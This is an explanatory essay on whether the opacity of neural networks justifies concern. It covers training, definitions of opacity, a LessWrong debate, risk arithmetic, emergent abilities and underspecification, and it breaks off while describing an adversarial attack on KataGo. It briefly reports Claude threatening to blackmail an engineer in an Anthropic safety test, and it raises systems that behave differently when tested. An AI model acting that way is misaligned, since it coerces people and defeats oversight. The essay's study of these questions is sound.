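# Whether the opacity of neural networks is a reason for concern

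## What is and is not understood about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by repeatedly correcting them against data. These networks recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold conversations and write software. Engineers build them routinely but mostly cannot say what procedure a finished network follows to turn an input into an output, and its behaviour sometimes surprises them. Researchers call this opacity, and call the network a black box.

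Some people think the opacity of neural networks is itself a reason for concern. Others reply that nobody fully understands the weather, the immune system or the human brain either, and that people live comfortably with all of these. Much of the dispute seems to depend on what "not understanding" means, since engineers plainly understand something about the networks.

### How a network works

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, usually along with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. For example, a neuron might have no constant and a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its inputs are 2 and 3 and its weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the sum and the output are both 1.6. If the second weight is changed to −1,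 the sum is −2 and the output is 0.

A network connects many neurons, usually in layers, with the outputs of one layer used as inputs to the next. Its architecture consists of the number of neurons, their arrangement and the choice of fixed function. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an architecture as defining a set of possible functions, from which a particular choice of weights selects one. The largest language models have up to trillions of weights.

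A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, the input is text that has been cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and turned into numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers into a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token, with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this many times produces a poem or a computer program, one token at a time.

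Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. Engineers choose a loss function, a score for how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual way to lower the score is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss (how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly) and moves the weight a small step the other way:

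new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A network with a single weight *w* shows how training works. Its output is *w* times its input, *w* starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The first output is 2, which misses by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is −16, so a step size of 0.1 raises *w* by 1.6 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. After several more steps *w* settles very close to 3, and it is easy to see that the network has learned to multiply by three. Training a language model involves the same kind of correction to billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading those weights.

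Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in existing text. Later training adjusts the same weights so that the model behaves like an assistant. Engineers also test the network on examples held back from training, and change the training settings if it does badly. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

### The recipe, the training and the result

The architecture, training rule and objective of a neural network are all understood. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people had to write the architecture and training rule as code, because otherwise nothing would run. The mathematics is mostly matrices and calculus, at a level many students learn in college.

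Researchers understand the course of training less well. They can record every weight at every step, yet the process still surprises them. Stein and Raidl list several examples. In grokking, a network first does well only on its training examples and then, long afterwards, starts doing well on new ones. In benign overfitting, it fits even the errors in its training data but still performs well on new data. Despite much work, researchers have only partly explained these effects. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the difficulty will never go away, because it comes from features of training, such as sensitivity to the starting weights, that nobody could remove without changing how networks learn. Their argument is philosophical and rests on an analogy with complex systems in nature, so it supports little more than the conclusion that some of the difficulty may be irreducible.

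The largest gap in understanding is how a trained network produces its outputs. Gyges asked Claude for a poem about bees in a particular metre and got one. Part of the explanation is easy, since Gyges requested the poem and the training data contained poems, text about bees, and poems about bees. But Gyges cannot say how the matrices produce the poem, and nobody could have worked out from the training code which poem would appear. More generally, Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on data they were not trained on.

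### The contrast with Deep Blue

Not all AI has been like this. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also contained many numbers. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, its builders could have said exactly what every number meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. "Every" is a strong claim from writers with a case to make, but it fits the design slides that the team presented at Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. The team took the terms Deep Blue used to judge a position from chess books, added more to deal with known weaknesses of chess computers, and left room to patch new weaknesses as they turned up.

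Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and no person could have checked that search move by move or reliably predicted what it would play. But its builders could explain briefly and accurately that it searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions by listed criteria. This gave them mechanistic understanding, which means having a description of a system's parts and steps that is short enough to reason with and accurate enough to predict the effect of changes. Nobody has such a description of a large language model's parts and steps.

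The philosopher Boge draws a similar line between AI and large computer simulations. A climate simulation may also be too fast and intricate for anyone to follow in detail, but Boge argues that AI systems have a further kind of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises his distinction as one between how a network learns and what it learns. Deep Blue's builders had no trouble with the "what", because they had programmed it themselves.

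The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could only play chess. Its builders could label the parts because people already had a workable theory of good chess to write down. Nobody had a comparable theory of conversation, and decades of AI research before language models had not produced a program that could talk like a person.

### What opacity means

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the standard philosophical definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Opacity is therefore relative to the knower, as with an engine that is opaque to most drivers but clear to a mechanic.

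*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation. When a bank's system turns down a credit card application, the applicant may not know why, but the bank could find out. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity. If the system uses machine learning, the bank's own analysts may not know either, which is the "standard" black box. Opacity is "deep" when no expert could find out even with the best efforts. It is not settled whether language models are standard black boxes or deeply opaque.

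There is also a well-known classification by source, which Jenna Burrell proposed in 2016 and which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates:

- Secrecy. A company or state hides how its system works. Disclosure would fix this.
- Technical illiteracy. The user lacks the training to make sense of the system, like a motorist peering under the bonnet. Education would fix this, or hiring an expert.
- Scale and complexity. Training optimises a huge number of values at once, with no regard to whether the outcome suits human ways of reasoning. Neither disclosure nor education fixes this, and it is the source that matters most in the dispute about neural networks.

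Stein and Raidl also distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights came to have their values. The two are connected because training produces the function, but someone could make progress on one without much progress on the other. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise separates two kinds of opacity and asks which properties of networks are enough to produce each.

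A neural network remains opaque even to a developer with full access to it. The developer has every weight, can record every number in a forward pass, and could in principle redo the calculation by hand. In a network that uses 100 billion weights for each token, producing a single token would take roughly 100 billion multiplications, or more than 3,000 years for a person doing one a second without sleep. Completing the calculation would not give that person a better idea of why the network produced that token.

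Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. Someone who could track every molecule in a glass of water would have "a mountain of computer tape", but would still need to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. If Anyone Builds It makes the point with a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers everything the differential does, but a person who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. Similarly, a network's weights describe it completely but at the wrong level, and no one has yet worked out most of the mechanisms that would explain its behaviour. Some behaviour may have no such mechanism. Gyges suspects that a sufficiently optimised network may have no explanation shorter than the network itself, though this is a prediction he has not demonstrated.

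Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. Gyges calls language models unreliable narrators of their own workings, and Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about the copy of Claude that a user talks to. Access to the weights is still useful, because a researcher can change any of them and run the network again. Most research on what networks compute depends on this.

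### Five abilities that "understanding" covers

When someone says that people do or do not understand a system, they could have any of at least five abilities in mind. Everyday life has plenty of cases where one of them turns up without the next:

1. Building it. A baker can make a sourdough starter from flour and water without being able to say which day it will first rise properly.
2. Predicting it. Anyone with a tide table knows when high water will come, and can do nothing to delay it.
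3. Controlling it. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), gave the example of a horse in an interview with Lawfare. People train horses and ride them, and when one stops dead the rider may have no idea why.
4. Explaining one output. The owner of a dead phone may know perfectly well that it died because it fell in the sink, and have no notion of how a phone works.
5. Knowing the mechanism. This is what a locksmith has for a lock, or an engineer for a refrigerator.

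These abilities are listed roughly in order of difficulty, but having a later one does not guarantee having the earlier ones. For example, anybody can understand how a lottery machine works, but this doesn't help them predict which numbers it will draw.

Developers can build large language models and predict a fair amount of their behavior in general terms, but much less in detail. For example, a model asked for a reply in French will almost always give one. Training and instructions shape most of what a model does, but they sometimes fail. Explanations of single outputs tend to be educated guesses. In one safety test, Anthropic gave Claude access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Anthropic could not fully explain why, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2025. Researchers have worked out a few pieces of the underlying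 mechanism.

Two people can disagree about whether anyone understands trained neural networks and both be right, if one means how to control them and the other means how they work internally.

### What researchers say about the state of understanding

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black box issue, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. The signers of the US statement included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Neel Nanda, who leads work on the internals of networks at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false.

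Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum, soon admitted under pressure that it was untrue. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread what he signed. Both men were speaking for themselves, and *If Anyone Builds It*, which recounts the episode, reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

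More recent statements take the opposite view. In May 2024 a UK parliamentary committee named the black box as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI, according to Wired-Gov. The same year Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate" to say that the field does not understand how neural networks work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in Geneva that the company had "certainly" not solved interpretability, the study of what networks compute inside, and drew a comparison with human brains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025), by more than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, set out what remained to be done. Three months later Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented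 in the history of technology".

Amodei's company studies interpretability and has an interest in people thinking it important, but few dispute his claim that the models are opaque. Axios found in 2025 that none of the AI companies disputed that their models were black boxes. The companies answered that people do not need to understand a technology fully to tame it or trust it.

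## The argument that opacity is ordinary, and the reply

The AI companies say that people can trust a technology without fully understanding it. A commenter called 1a3orn made a more careful version of that argument in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety post. Thane Ruthenis (2023) had claimed in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* that the public does not know how opaque AI systems are and would worry more if it did. 1a3orn replied that many other things are just as opaque and that people are quite comfortable with them.

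### Ruthenis's claim about the public

People who know modern AI take the opacity of trained networks for granted. Ruthenis suspected that everyone else still thinks of AI as ordinary software, where a programmer wrote each ability and could explain it. People who think this tacitly trust that somebody understands the system and knows why it can't go catastrophically wrong. Ruthenis expected concern to rise once they lost that trust, hoped it would help campaigns for regulation, and proposed the message "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

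Ruthenis admitted to having no hard data, and several commenters doubted the premise. One had a relative who edits photos for a living and whose customers often don't know what a file is. The commenter wrote that to such people every computer is already magic, and that when it breaks they take it to a more powerful wizard. This doesn't seem to weaken Ruthenis's claim much, since the customers still assume that someone knows how the computer works.

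In a later survey of Americans by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, 45% thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses survey results in which 52% of people who don't use AI knew what an AI "hallucination" is (a confident falsehood), compared with 49% of people who do. So using AI does not seem to teach people much about it.

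These figures support Ruthenis's claim about what people believe. They don't show that learning the truth would alarm anyone, and most people in the Searchlight survey already supported regulating AI. By June 2025 Axios was also carrying the message to a large audience.

### 1a3orn's argument

1a3orn thought that people on LessWrong and elsewhere were overstating how little anyone understands language models, and began by asking what it would mean to "understand" a forward pass. One possible answer uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A trained network's full graph has an enormous number of points and connections. Understanding the network would mean replacing that graph with a sparse one, which has a handful of points with readable labels and still lets a person work out what will happen. A thermostat has a sparse graph, in which a cold room closes a switch,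 the switch starts the boiler, and the boiler warms the room. Understanding in this sense is close to what the previous section called mechanistic understanding.

With the steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a system, in the sense that matters here, is to have a sparse causal graph of it with readable labels.
2. Nobody understands large language models in this sense.
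3. Nobody understands the weather, the exhaust of a rocket, another person's brain or (probably) the immune system in this sense either.
4. People are comfortable with all of these, and they are right to be.
5. So the lack of this kind of understanding is not enough to make a system frightening.
6. So the fact that nobody understands language models in this sense is not enough to make them frightening.

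The words "and they are right to be" are a paraphrase. 1a3orn wrote that people are deeply comfortable with such things, that engineers or forecasters handle them well, and that they are "not frightening at all". The argument depends on the last claim as well as the first, because people can be comfortable with something dangerous, as many smokers once were.

1a3orn also argued that developers can control a model through its training even if they can't usefully edit the finished product.

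Dean W. Ball makes a more ambitious argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He describes neural networks as emergent orders, meaning organised systems that nobody designed, like markets, crystals and brains. Such systems are almost always hard to explain. Ball borrows a reason from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if even someone with perfect information can only find out what it will do by working through every step. If neural networks are like this, a rule requiring a perfect explanation of them may be impossible to satisfy. Ball concludes that people should stop treating opacity as a flaw, though he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable.

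If Ball is right that a full explanation will never come, it would be unreasonable to demand one, but whatever confidence it would have given is still missing. If no surveyor can get into the cellar of a house, the buyer shouldn't insist on a report about it, but still doesn't know whether the cellar floods.

### The replies

One commenter, whose name is missing from the copy of the thread, answered that understanding a thing is different from creating it. People did not create the weather, and they seem to be too careless where they do alter it. The difference matters most in deciding what to do, because a company can choose not to build or release a model, whereas weather happens regardless. It therefore makes sense to ask the company for reasons before it goes ahead. Creation alone does not make a thing more dangerous, since people make plenty of harmless things.

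The same commenter gave separate reasons for being comfortable with the opacity of people and the immune system. People's preferences are mostly not too crazy, and those whose preferences are crazy don't have superhuman abilities. Doctors' limited understanding of the immune system limits how far they can interfere with it. Neither reason depends on sparse causal graphs, and neither automatically applies to a language model. Another commenter added that the danger from an opaque thing usually has known limits. For example, a drug won't harm anyone who doesn't take it.

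Ruthenis replied that people are rarely comfortable with something for only one reason, but that with AI many rely heavily on the belief that it is "just software". Telling them that it is as chaotic as the weather and as incomprehensible as a human brain would hardly reassure them. This is a plausible prediction about the public, but it does not establish that the public would be right. 1a3orn had also warned that "understand" is a vague word that gets vaguer under political pressure.

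Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objected to the wording. In the same thread, he grouped trained networks with crop varieties and most drugs, whose behaviour is often hard to explain, rather than with bridges and aeroplanes. He thought it would be a little misleading to tell the public that we have "no idea" how crops work. Ruthenis answered that learning that AI belongs with the opaque things should make a person think it less safe than before, but doesn't show that it is as safe as crops, because members of a class need not be equally safe.

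According to another comment, the public was wary of genetically engineered plants because nobody understood their internal details, but people were partly reassured because humans had been altering plants by breeding for thousands of years. The commenter gave no evidence for this account. If it is right, experience reassured people even though they lacked understanding, and there is much less experience with a new technology.

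### What the argument refutes

1a3orn's examples refute one common inference, that a system must be dangerous because it is opaque. A single opaque but safe system is enough to refute it, so critics would gain little by discrediting one or two of the examples. The inference that a system must be safe because engineers understand it also fails. One commenter pointed out that engineers understand computer viruses.

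A system's opacity still supports a more modest conclusion, that one possible ground for confidence in the system is missing. The weather and the immune system don't count against this, because they only show that people can have other grounds.

The same reasoning applies to restaurants. Most people eat happily at a friend's house though no hygiene inspector has ever seen the kitchen, so a lack of inspection doesn't by itself show that food is unsafe. But a diner who assumed that a restaurant had passed its inspection, and then learns that it was never inspected, has lost a reason to trust it. The example of the friend's kitchen doesn't restore that reason. Years of dinners without food poisoning make the friend's kitchen acceptable, and the diner may not have that history with the restaurant.

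Byrnes (2023) took a similar position a few weeks before the exchange, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was answering an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which he thought much too low. He hoped everyone could accept that it might take decades to explain why a language model gave one word and not another, but that anyone who trains a model can inspect and adjust every number in it. Byrnes, himself a pessimist, conceded that neither fact by itself should make a person optimistic or pessimistic, though either can be part of a larger argument.

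### A worked example

The more a person relied on one ground for confidence, the more it matters to lose it, and a little probability theory makes this precise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

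The same formula applies if "the reasoning is sound" becomes "the makers understand the system":

risk = (risk if they understand × chance that they do) + (risk if they don't × chance that they don't)

The numbers that follow are purely illustrative and are nobody's estimate of the danger from AI. Say that the risk of some serious accident is 0.1% if the makers understand the system and 5% if they don't. A person who is 95% sure that they understand it should put the risk at

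(0.1% × 0.95) + (5% × 0.05) = 0.095% + 0.25% = 0.345%

If this person then learns that the makers do not understand the system, the estimate goes to 5%, more than fourteen times higher. The system itself hasn't changed. How far a person's estimate moves depends on what they assumed beforehand:

| Chance the person gave that the makers understand | Estimated risk before the news | Estimated risk after the news |
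|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.345% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.55% | 5% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

A person who never assumed that anyone understood the system does not become more concerned on learning that nobody does. This may partly explain why AI researchers can treat opacity as old news while outsiders find it alarming. The two groups could agree completely about how dangerous opacity is and differ only in when they learned about it.

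1a3orn could accept all of this arithmetic and reject the 5%. If good training and testing keep the risk at 0.2% even when nobody understands the system, the estimate of the person who was 95% sure rises only from 0.105% to 0.2%, which is nearly double but still small. So the disagreement is about how much riskier a system is when its makers don't understand it, and settling that requires evidence about AI rather than a list of other opaque things.

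Doubts about an argument that a risk is tiny nearly always raise the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues agree, though, that in general more uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. A good record in use or a convincing set of tests could therefore make up for much of the missing understanding, as long as it doesn't depend on the same assumptions.

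Nobody has measured the two risks in the formula, so they have to be estimated. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had warned against without large statistical trials to go on. Probabilities in risk management are often rough, contested and drawn from expert judgement, and people who can't avoid a decision have to work with them anyway. With numbers this rough, the formula is more useful for showing which way an estimate should move than how far.

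### Questions for any analogy

To carry comfort over from the weather or the immune system to a neural network, someone has to show that the reasons for the comfort carry over too. Five questions help to check this:

- Who made the system? If people made it, they can change the design or hold it back, and someone can be held to account for it. If nobody made it, the only choice is how to live with it.
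- How long have people observed it, and in what conditions? A long record can stand in for understanding, but only while the system and its surroundings stay much as they were. Several years with one model say less about its successor.
- How far can its harm spread? A bad batch of a drug reaches the people who take it. Thousands of companies may use copies of the same model at once, and a fault in its weights is then in every copy.
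- Does it pursue goals? A commenter in the thread noted that a new crop variety will not resist control in ways that plants don't usually resist it. A capable system with a goal might work around an obstacle that would stop a plant. People dispute how far today's networks have goals in this sense.
- Does it react to being tested? A bridge carries an inspector's lorry exactly as it carries any other lorry, so the test is informative. A restaurant owner who knows the date of the inspection can scrub the kitchen the night before.

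## How a network comes to behave unpredictably

People who compare neural networks to the weather usually mean that both are hard to predict. But a system can be hard to predict in two different ways, and people have to cope with each one differently.

A system is unpredictable in detail if nobody can predict the exact outcome, but people know the possible outcomes and roughly how often each occurs. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land next, but it knows that each of the 37 pockets on a European wheel comes up about equally often, and that is enough for it to make money.

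A system is unpredictable in kind if it does something nobody had listed as a possible outcome. The builders who first put asbestos sheets into houses could have estimated how many would crack, and bought spares. They did not expect the dust to cause cancer decades later, and the spare sheets did nothing to prevent it.

The line between anticipated and unanticipated outcomes is not sharp. A list of possible outcomes that includes "something goes wrong" covers every failure, but that entry is too vague to help anyone prepare. The line also depends on who makes the list, because an outcome that surprises one engineer may be familiar to another.

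Language models pick tokens with some randomness, so someone who asks twice for a poem about bees gets two different poems. Nobody minds that variation, but other sources of unpredictability are more troubling. Training is sensitive to small differences, larger networks gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, networks that have learned different rules can get the same good test score, and an opponent can search for inputs that make a network fail.

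### Sensitivity in training

Stein and Raidl trace much of the difficulty in understanding training to three features that it shares with complex systems in nature.

One of these is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for animal populations, in which the population is a fraction of the largest possible one:

next population = 4 × population × (1 − population)

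A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations, but one that starts at 0.52 is above 0.99. The atmosphere is similarly sensitive to its starting conditions.

A network's weights start as random numbers. According to Stein and Raidl, the exact numbers matter less than the method for drawing them, including how widely they are spread. With a bad method, many neurons start in a range where their output barely responds to changes, so training hardly moves the weights and the network learns slowly or not at all. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one method but failed with another that differed in a single setting. In another, the choice of method changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. The error of the best image-recognition systems in a leading contest fell by slightly more than that between 2012 and 2017, from 16% to 2.3%.

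Training also involves feedback. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The slope for the first weight depends on the current value of the second, so every change to one alters the next change to the other. With billions of weights, no one has found a usable formula for predicting how training will proceed. Researchers have to run it to find out, then draw general conclusions from their experiments. Stein and Raidl note that some of these results have not held up when others repeated the work.

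The third feature is sensitivity to the training data. A small change in the data can have a disproportionately large effect on what a network learns. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers altered one training image too slightly for a person to see, and the finished network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers chose this alteration, known as an adversarial example, for its effect, so an accidental change would usually matter much less. The order of the examples also matters. Networks that learned to recognise shapes did better or worse depending on when they moved from simple shapes, such as squares and circles, to more varied ones.

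Most of this unpredictability is in the details. A developer can train a small network twenty times from different random starts, see how much the results vary and keep a good one, which meteorologists cannot do with the atmosphere. Because the weights normally stay fixed after training, a network that was sensitive during training is not necessarily erratic in use. Stein and Raidl write about how networks learn from labelled examples, and do not estimate how often a finished chatbot will surprise its users.

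Training a model repeatedly to see how much the results vary offers only limited reassurance. The largest models are too expensive to train twenty times, and repeated runs reveal only the differences that someone thinks to measure.

### Scale and new abilities

Some effects of making a network larger are remarkably easy to predict. Researchers have found that the training loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as the models grow, a regularity called a scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

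L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate e, a, b, α and β from training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten would roughly halve the second term.

This lets a company train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. But customers buy a model to do particular tasks, such as adding up a column of figures or finding a bug, and it is much harder to predict when a model will be able to do a given task.

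*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. LaMDA, a Google model, did the same at 68 billion.

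A striking example is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was at fault, and suggested building a different type of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion weights, and it did better than guessing. So even after seeing GPT-3 fail, the people who knew it best did not foresee that making it larger would be enough.

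Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less mysterious explanation. They argued that the models were improving smoothly all along, and that the sudden jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, then:

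chance that the whole answer is right = (chance that each token is right)^(number of tokens)

For an answer ten tokens long, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The third column falls steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would usually score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability completely.

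Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two ways of marking. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. They produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough way to mark them.

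Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not really independent, though the formula matched the pattern of results well. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict marking caused the jumps. They thought it an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that multiple-choice marking has its own sharp threshold. But Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think their paper had fully refuted the idea of emergence.

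Part of the disagreement is about what needs predicting. Someone sending money to a ten-digit account number gets no benefit from nine correct digits. Similarly, when every step of a long task has to succeed, steady improvement at each step can produce a sudden change in whether a model can finish the task. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a careful observer could predict that change by measuring the steps, but only for a task they had thought to measure.

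Forecasting has remained difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in method could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, the scores of one research group's models improved smoothly, while those of another's rose and fell, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text.

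Lourie and colleagues drew on only a few earlier studies, and they think better methods may fix some of these problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in the amount of computation in controlled settings, but frequently departs from one in realistic settings. It therefore forecasts the best performance that models could reach with a given amount of computation, instead of the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as an unsolved problem, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still treats the unpredictability as real.

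Researchers who already test for an ability know it might appear, so they are mostly surprised by when it does. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, its existence can also be a surprise. Wei and colleagues thought that probably nobody knew all the tasks the language models of 2022 could already do.

### Networks that pass the same test with different rules

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera and his steering, then let it take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that he found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using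 the roadside grass to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

On the roads where Pomerleau trained it, "follow the road" and "follow the grass" led to the same steering. Nothing in the training favoured the rule he wanted. A simplified steering network with two inputs, one for the edge of the road and one for the grass, shows how this can happen:

steering = (edge weight × edge signal) + (grass weight × grass signal)

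Suppose that on every training road the two signals are equal, and that the right amount of steering is the same number. Then any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect results. Because the signals are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. The random starting weights therefore decide which rule the network ends up with. The last column gives the steering on a bridge where the edge signal is 1, the grass signal is 0 and the right answer is 1:

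| Starting weights (edge, grass) | Weights after training | Steering on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.4 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.4, 0.6 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0 |

All three networks would get full marks on any test that used ordinary roads. Only the first would get across the bridge safely.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. The developer gets one of these networks more or less arbitrarily.

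To see how common this was, the researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same systems repeatedly and varied only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that sets the random starting weights). The resulting networks scored nearly equally on the usual test. But their results differed, in some cases widely, on stress tests, which check how well a network performs on particular groups of people, altered images or data from a different source. This happened in every application the team tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

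D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. Those marks helped it score well on the test, so other networks trained on the same pictures would probably learn to use them too. With underspecification, by contrast, one network may have a defect that another trained in the same way lacks, so a developer who has thoroughly checked the first can't assume that the second is safe.

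The study is from 2020, and large language models may be somewhat different. Lourie and colleagues point to several later studies in which language models with the same training loss did about equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size. This suggests that models with equal scores perform more alike on other tasks than D'Amour's results imply, at least for average performance. But in the data that Lourie and colleagues examined, the choice of training text could change how well models with the same loss did on a task. Further training can also have surprising effects, including on behaviour that the developers did not intend to change.

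Pomerleau's swerve was unpredictable in kind when it happened, because nobody had listed turning off the road at bridges as a possible failure. Engineers now know that networks pick up shortcuts, and they test for the ones they can think of. Grass was at least something a person could see and name. Most people would not think to test a school bus detector with a pattern of black and yellow stripes, but in 2014 a team led by the computer scientist Jeff Clune found that image networks would label such a pattern as a school bus, and wiggly lines as a starfish. The same patterns fooled networks that had learned from different sets of pictures.

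### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Clune's team found those patterns by searching for them. A fault that appears once in a million ordinary uses may never affect anyone, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. A network's failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack.

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be hard to beat because it plays far better than any human and had learned by playing against itself, which should expose weaknesses.

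The researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It began with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

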